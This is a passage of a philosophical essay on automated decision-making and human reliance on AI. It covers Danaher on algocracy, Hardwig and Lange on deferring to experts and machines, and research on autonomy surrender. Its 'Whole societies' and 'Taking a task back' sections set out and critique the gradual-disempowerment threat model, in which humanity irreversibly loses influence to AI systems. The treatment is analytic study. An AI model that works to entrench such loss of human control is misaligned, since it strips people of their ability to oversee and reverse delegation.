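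The first premise depends on what makes a decision legitimate. Danaher thinks that both results and procedures matter. Otherwise, a court could legitimately mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate, or a government could legitimately do something disastrous after respectfully consulting everyone. He thinks citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors a program uses to pick out likely tax evaders. Just knowing that the program does this isn't enough, but they don't have to understand every line of its code.

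For the second premise, he gives the example of Amazon's warehouses. Staff traditionally stored similar goods together, so anyone could learn where to look. Under "chaotic storage", software gives each item a barcode and assigns it to whatever shelf has space, so a book may end up beside a saucepan. This wastes less space and moves stock faster. Workers know why the company uses this system, but they can't keep track of where everything is, and they need the software to plot a route to each item.

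Danaher fears that governments will first adopt systems that citizens can understand, then gradually replace those systems with ones that citizens can't. Companies and agencies keep their methods secret, and machine-learning software often can't show why it produced a result. New programs also run on top of old ones, so someone who understands one program may still not understand the decision.

The warehouse is a good example of lost comprehension but a weaker one of lost legitimacy, because Amazon isn't exercising public authority over its staff when it stores a saucepan among the books. Danaher's second premise also needs a comparison with decisions made before automation, since a citizen whose claim an official refused in 1980 may not have known why either.

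Software can even make some decisions easier to examine. Micah Altman, an information scientist at MIT, points out in the same Pew Research Center collection that people can rerun and audit automated systems in far more detail than they can examine human decisions. Suppose a benefits agency reruns 1,000 old claims and changes only the applicants' ages. If 80 decisions change, the agency knows, without reading the code, that age affects the result. An official asked to judge the same 1,000 claims twice would remember some of them and might hide a prejudice.

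Such a test helps people understand a decision, but it doesn't let them take part in making it. They also need someone with access to the system to run the test. Altman sees few organisations that act for individuals in this way, and doubts they will appear on a large scale within 15 years. He also expects officials with final authority to work mostly from automated analyses and scores, which would leave them little to do except catch obvious anomalies. His view therefore supports Danaher's second premise as a forecast, but it doesn't show that software makes this outcome unavoidable.

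### The cost of refusing

Governments could refuse to use algorithms that people can't follow. Danaher thinks this would be hard, because the technology is already widespread and often goes unnoticed, but his main objection is moral. For example, tax agencies are short of staff, and software can find connections between financial records that their officials miss. Without the software, a government may collect less money for public services.

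Human officials may also treat people less fairly than automated systems do. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that officials have unconscious biases when choosing whom to investigate, and that automation could protect minorities by limiting officials' discretion. Zarsky also suggests that some of the unease about automation comes from a privileged majority who expect human officials to favour them. Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, because programmers can build their own biases into software. But he thinks programmers who look for such biases may be able to reduce them.

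These drawbacks arise only where the software works better than the people it replaces, so an agency should have to show that its software does. A government can also use software for some decisions and not others. For example, it could let software suggest which tax returns to audit, since an innocent taxpayer can produce her receipts, but not whom to arrest.

### Four ways to keep people involved

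Danaher considers four ways to keep the benefits of algorithms without excluding people from decisions. One is human review, which a 1995 European directive, the predecessor of the GDPR, already required in some cases. Some scholars would also give people notice that an algorithm has targeted them, a hearing to examine its logic, and an appeal to an impartial judge.

Danaher doubts that review is enough, because reviewers may be unable to understand the software. If only specialists can, courts and citizens will have to trust them, which replaces rule by algorithm (algocracy) with rule by experts (epistocracy). But courts already depend on specialists to explain DNA evidence, and most people don't think this makes every such verdict illegitimate. Danaher accepts that people already defer to experts, but regards this as a compromise they should overcome if they can. His objection is much weaker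 where each side can hire its own specialist and question the other's, as the lawyers in the chicken price-fixing case could.

Another possibility is to improve people's minds with drugs or implants. Danaher argues that modest improvements, which would bring more people up to roughly the best human abilities, can't enable anyone to follow a process that uses billions of pieces of data. Similarly, if a drug doubled the speed of the office's ten readers, they would still get through only 2,400 of the 10,000 daily reports. But modest enhancement might work alongside review. The law could restrict governments to systems that the ablest people can understand, and enhancement could let many more citizens understand those systems too. This would require treatments that don't yet exist, access for everybody and a great deal of teaching.

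Some writers favour "sousveillance", in which citizens use their own cameras and devices to record the authorities. Danaher thinks this is unlikely to help, because a recording can show what an inspector did at someone's door but not why a program sent him there.

The last option is for people to work with software of their own, which could explain the decisions of other software. Danaher objects that large organisations hold most of the data, and that most people would have to rely on someone else to build their assistant. He also draws a warning from chess, where teams of people and computers reportedly played better than either alone when he was writing. Top players could weaken their teams because they were too ready to overrule the computer. A citizen might likewise get the best results by following advice she doesn't understand.

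One philosophical reply is that tools can become part of a person's mind, so an assistant's understanding might count as its user's. Danaher answers that legitimate participation requires conscious understanding. Someone who uses a calculator gets the right answer without following the steps.

Language models have made this kind of partnership much more realistic. A woman who loses a benefit can ask a chatbot to explain a 20-page letter and help her write an appeal, which gives her a choice she might not otherwise have had. But if the agency keeps the factors behind its decision secret, as the credit agency SCHUFA did, the chatbot can only guess at them. A chatbot is therefore most useful when the law also forces the agency to disclose its reasons.

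Danaher also considers merging people with machines, for example by replacing parts of the brain with artificial ones. This is speculative, and he doubts it would help unless people also joined their minds to the systems that govern them. If everyone did that, there might no longer be separate individuals whose participation needed protecting. He concludes that some combination of review and enhancement is the most viable answer, but he isn't confident it will arrive in time.

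### Relying on what others know

Danaher would like people to depend less on experts. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that such dependence is unavoidable and can be rational. Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer, although he has never examined the evidence. He could investigate any one of his beliefs, but he doesn't have time to investigate them all, and some are too difficult for him. He struggled with first-year calculus, so he may never be able to check the theory of relativity.

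Hardwig argues that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim. The layperson's reasons concern the expert, such as whether she has done the necessary research, and he may be unable to understand her reasons for the claim. Hardwig thinks it is still rational for him to believe it. In his view, being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself, because someone who insisted on thinking for himself about everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

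A patient can check on a heart specialist by asking other doctors about her, but as Hardwig points out, this only extends the patient's reliance on experts. Step 4 of the argument describes the same situation with machines in place of the doctors. Needing one machine to check another isn't by itself a new loss of agency, because patients have always been in much the same position.

Dependence can also increase what a person can do. The cognitive scientist Lia DiBello told Pew Research Center that people with implanted medical devices can see how changes in their habits affect their hearts without waiting for an appointment. They depend on the device, but it lets them act sooner on what they learn. DiBello thinks technology has so far mostly freed people for higher-level decisions, though she accepts that further automation could overwhelm some people and erode their skills.

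Hardwig adds that a chain of people who trust one another has to end with somebody who has the evidence. In the office, the head trusts the briefing, the briefing summarises a report, and the report comes from an engineer who saw the cracked valve. If the language model invented the valve, there is no engineer at the end of the chain who saw it. The head's trust might still be reasonable if the briefings are usually accurate, but this one gives her no connection to the facts.

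His argument is also more about what people should believe now than about whether they can stop relying on an expert later. It may be rational for a clerk to defer to software in every case, even if she gradually loses the ability to work without it.

### When the expert is a machine

Some philosophers think an AI system can be an authority much as a human expert can. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, suggests that authority depends on being in a much better position to get the answer right, not on having beliefs or wanting to communicate them. On this view, a program could be an authority if it reads X-rays more accurately than a doctor, even if nobody can follow its reasoning, just as patients often can't follow a doctor's.

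If such a program exists, the doctor could replace her own reasons with its answer. Lange calls this "AI preemptionism". The argument for it is based on track records, since a doctor who combines her judgement with that of a more reliable system may make more mistakes than if she accepted the system's answer.

Lange rejects this view. Even a very accurate system may lack a relevant fact, and its users may wrongly assume that it has already considered everything they know. Human experts may hesitate or contradict themselves, which warns listeners to be careful, but he thinks machines give fewer such signs. Recommendation software can also shape what people read, making it harder for them to discover that they trust the wrong source. A doctor who discards her own reasons in favor of a system's unexplained verdict has no reasons left to guide her if the verdict is wrong.

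He prefers to treat the machine's output as one strong reason among others. The user normally defers to a system with a proven advantage, but withholds or reconsiders her deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same mistakes.
- A similarly reliable person or system disagrees.
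- She has information that it plausibly did not consider.

The last situation applies to the office reader who knew the sensor had been replaced. Knowing this let her halve the number of errors, so Lange's rule can work better than either always deferring or always deciding independently.

Lange's rule may do less than he hopes to preserve people's skills. When none of the four situations applies, the user accepts the machine's answer, as a preemptionist would. To notice that one does apply, she has to think about the case first, which takes time an overloaded reader may not have. Lange acknowledges that his approach is demanding in practice.

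Some of the most important differences between human experts and machines come from how people organise their use. A doctor has a reason to take care because she can lose her licence over a careless diagnosis. A program has no licence to lose, but its maker has a similar reason if the law makes the maker pay for mistakes. Language models can also share errors, which can make a second model a worse check than a second doctor. When there are only a few suppliers, one company's change to its model can affect thousands of offices at once. These problems are good reasons to be careful about relying on the machines now for sale, but poor reasons to think that relying on a machine is wrong in principle, because legislators and buyers can reduce all of them.

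### Whole societies

One office can keep its human readers, but this becomes harder if its competitors replace theirs and charge less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to economies, states and cultures. It argues that humanity could permanently lose influence over all three even if no AI system seeks power and AI's abilities improve only gradually.

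People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have at least as much influence simply because institutions need their work. A government funded by income tax needs people who are healthy and educated enough to earn money. If its revenue came mainly from taxing AI companies' profits, it would have less reason to care whether its citizens were well or had a say.

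If people lose economic influence to AI, they could lose political influence too. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI replaced most workers, people would lose their bargaining power at work and, unless governments redistributed income, much of their influence as customers. AI companies could then use their growing profits to influence politics and public opinion, making it harder for voters to reverse the change.

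Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. In the absolute version, people can't afford basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In the relative version, people may be richer than today and have more choice as consumers, but they have less and less influence over the economy's goals. Rising GDP might hide this loss of influence.

Critics question several steps in this argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stopped improving while companies still needed people for the difficult parts of most jobs, workers would keep much of their bargaining power. But the assumption matters less for a single organisation, which can become dependent on mediocre software if it dismisses everyone who could do the job.

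People can also have political influence without working. Pensioners supply little labour, yet politicians in many democracies compete for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that today's pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, so a society with hardly any workers would be different. That is plausible, but nobody has observed such a society, so the argument rests on reasoning about incentives.

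Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish delegation from loss of agency and from permanent disempowerment. People may hand important decisions to AI without losing meaningful agency, and they may lose agency for a time and then recover it. Disempowerment becomes permanent only if they also lose every realistic way to restore their influence. Extensive delegation therefore doesn't show that people can't take decisions back, since they may still have the right to decide, other systems to turn to, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

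### Taking a task back

The right to take a task back can be impractical to use. Suppose the office can cancel its filter with 30 days' notice. Five years after the office bought the filter, most of the trained readers have left. Because the filter made it worthwhile to collect more, the office now receives 100,000 reports a day. The head can still cancel the filter, but reading everything would then take 834 people, and she would need years to hire and train them.

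She has easier options. She could buy a different filter, which would free her from one supplier but not from depending on software. Or she could cut the intake back to 10,000 reports and return to ten readers who choose for themselves what to read, if she can find ten with the necessary skills. But then she would lose whatever she was learning from the other 90,000.

Amazon's workers would face a similar problem if they lost the software that plots their routes. Suppose a warehouse holds a million items and 50 workers can each find, identify and re-shelve 100 an hour. Rearranging everything into a layout that people can learn would take them 25 eight-hour days, during which they could ship very few orders. No law forbids the change, but it is impractical for a company that loses customers after two days.

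Whether people can in practice take back a task they have delegated to an automated system depends on how long they can manage with the task undone and how long they would need to resume it. An office may be able to leave its reports unread for a week, but an intensive care unit can't leave its patients unmonitored for an hour. These times can change while the contract stays the same, so a legal right to cancel is weak evidence that a customer could take the task back.

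Expectations alone can make it harder to return work to people. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop developing a skill because they expect machines to take it over. If medical students expect software to read X-rays, fewer may train as radiologists. Hospitals short of radiologists would then need the software, even if it turned out worse than the students expected.

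Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that is "effectively irreversible", not just expensive to reverse. The head needs a budget to bring back human readers. If the managers who set it rely on the same software to learn about the office, she has to persuade them with information that the software selected. Similarly, citizens might need political influence to recover the influence they had lost. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this. However, new suppliers, a visible disaster or a court ruling could each help people regain influence, so their conclusion needs evidence that these would fail too.

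### Autonomy surrender

In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of how a person might lose the ability to take a task back, a process they call "autonomy surrender". It is broader than the "cognitive surrender" that Shaw and Nave described in people solving puzzles, because it builds up over months or years.

The theory separates a person's readiness to think for herself at a given moment from the skills she has built through practice. A quiet break may restore the readiness of a reader who has approved recommendations all day, but it won't bring back skills that have faded through years of disuse. The "silent cost" of AI assistance is that each use replaces a little practice without the person noticing.

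Margondai and colleagues predict that people can delegate a lot before reaching a "surrender threshold", after which working alone suddenly becomes much harder. They accept that relearning a skill is usually faster than learning it for the first time, but a pilot whose automatic controls fail has no time to relearn how to fly.

In the most advanced stage, called "preference inversion", a person prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task adequately without help, and denies or discounts the loss. Someone who hires an accountant because she knows she is bad at tax returns doesn't meet the third condition.

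An old objection to such fears is that Plato had Socrates warn that writing would make people forgetful, yet civilisation survived it. Margondai and colleagues reply that writing replaced only memory, whereas AI can replace judgement. They add that companies often design AI products to keep people using them, and that many systems learn about their users while the users practise less. These differences don't apply equally to every product. The office's filter learns from its readers' marks, but a supplier paid a fixed annual fee gains nothing if they spend longer using it.

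One proposed remedy is to build AI systems that let people resume control. At the user's request, the system would stop producing output, give her quiet time to think, and then return the decision to her. She would become fully responsible only if she had regained the ability to decide. Otherwise, a company could let her skills fade for years, hand her the controls during an emergency, and blame her for the accident.

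Margondai and colleagues say that this theory's central ideas still need testing, and that nobody has yet shown that any such design prevents long-term loss of skill. They propose following people with and without AI assistance and regularly testing how well each person works alone. A steady decline would count against the proposed threshold, while a long period of stable performance followed by a sharp drop would support it.

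The researchers would have to look at each person separately. If ten readers each fell suddenly from 90 per cent accuracy to 50 per cent, one reader a month, the group's average would fall steadily by four percentage points a month, even though no individual declined gradually. Something else, such as illness or a change in the reports, could also cause a sudden fall, so the researchers would need the comparison group as well.

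Preference inversion would be hard to detect by asking people whether they are happy with the software, because those who had lost the most might be content. The office would have to ask its readers how well they think they can work without the software, then compare their answers with their results on the reports they judge unaided.
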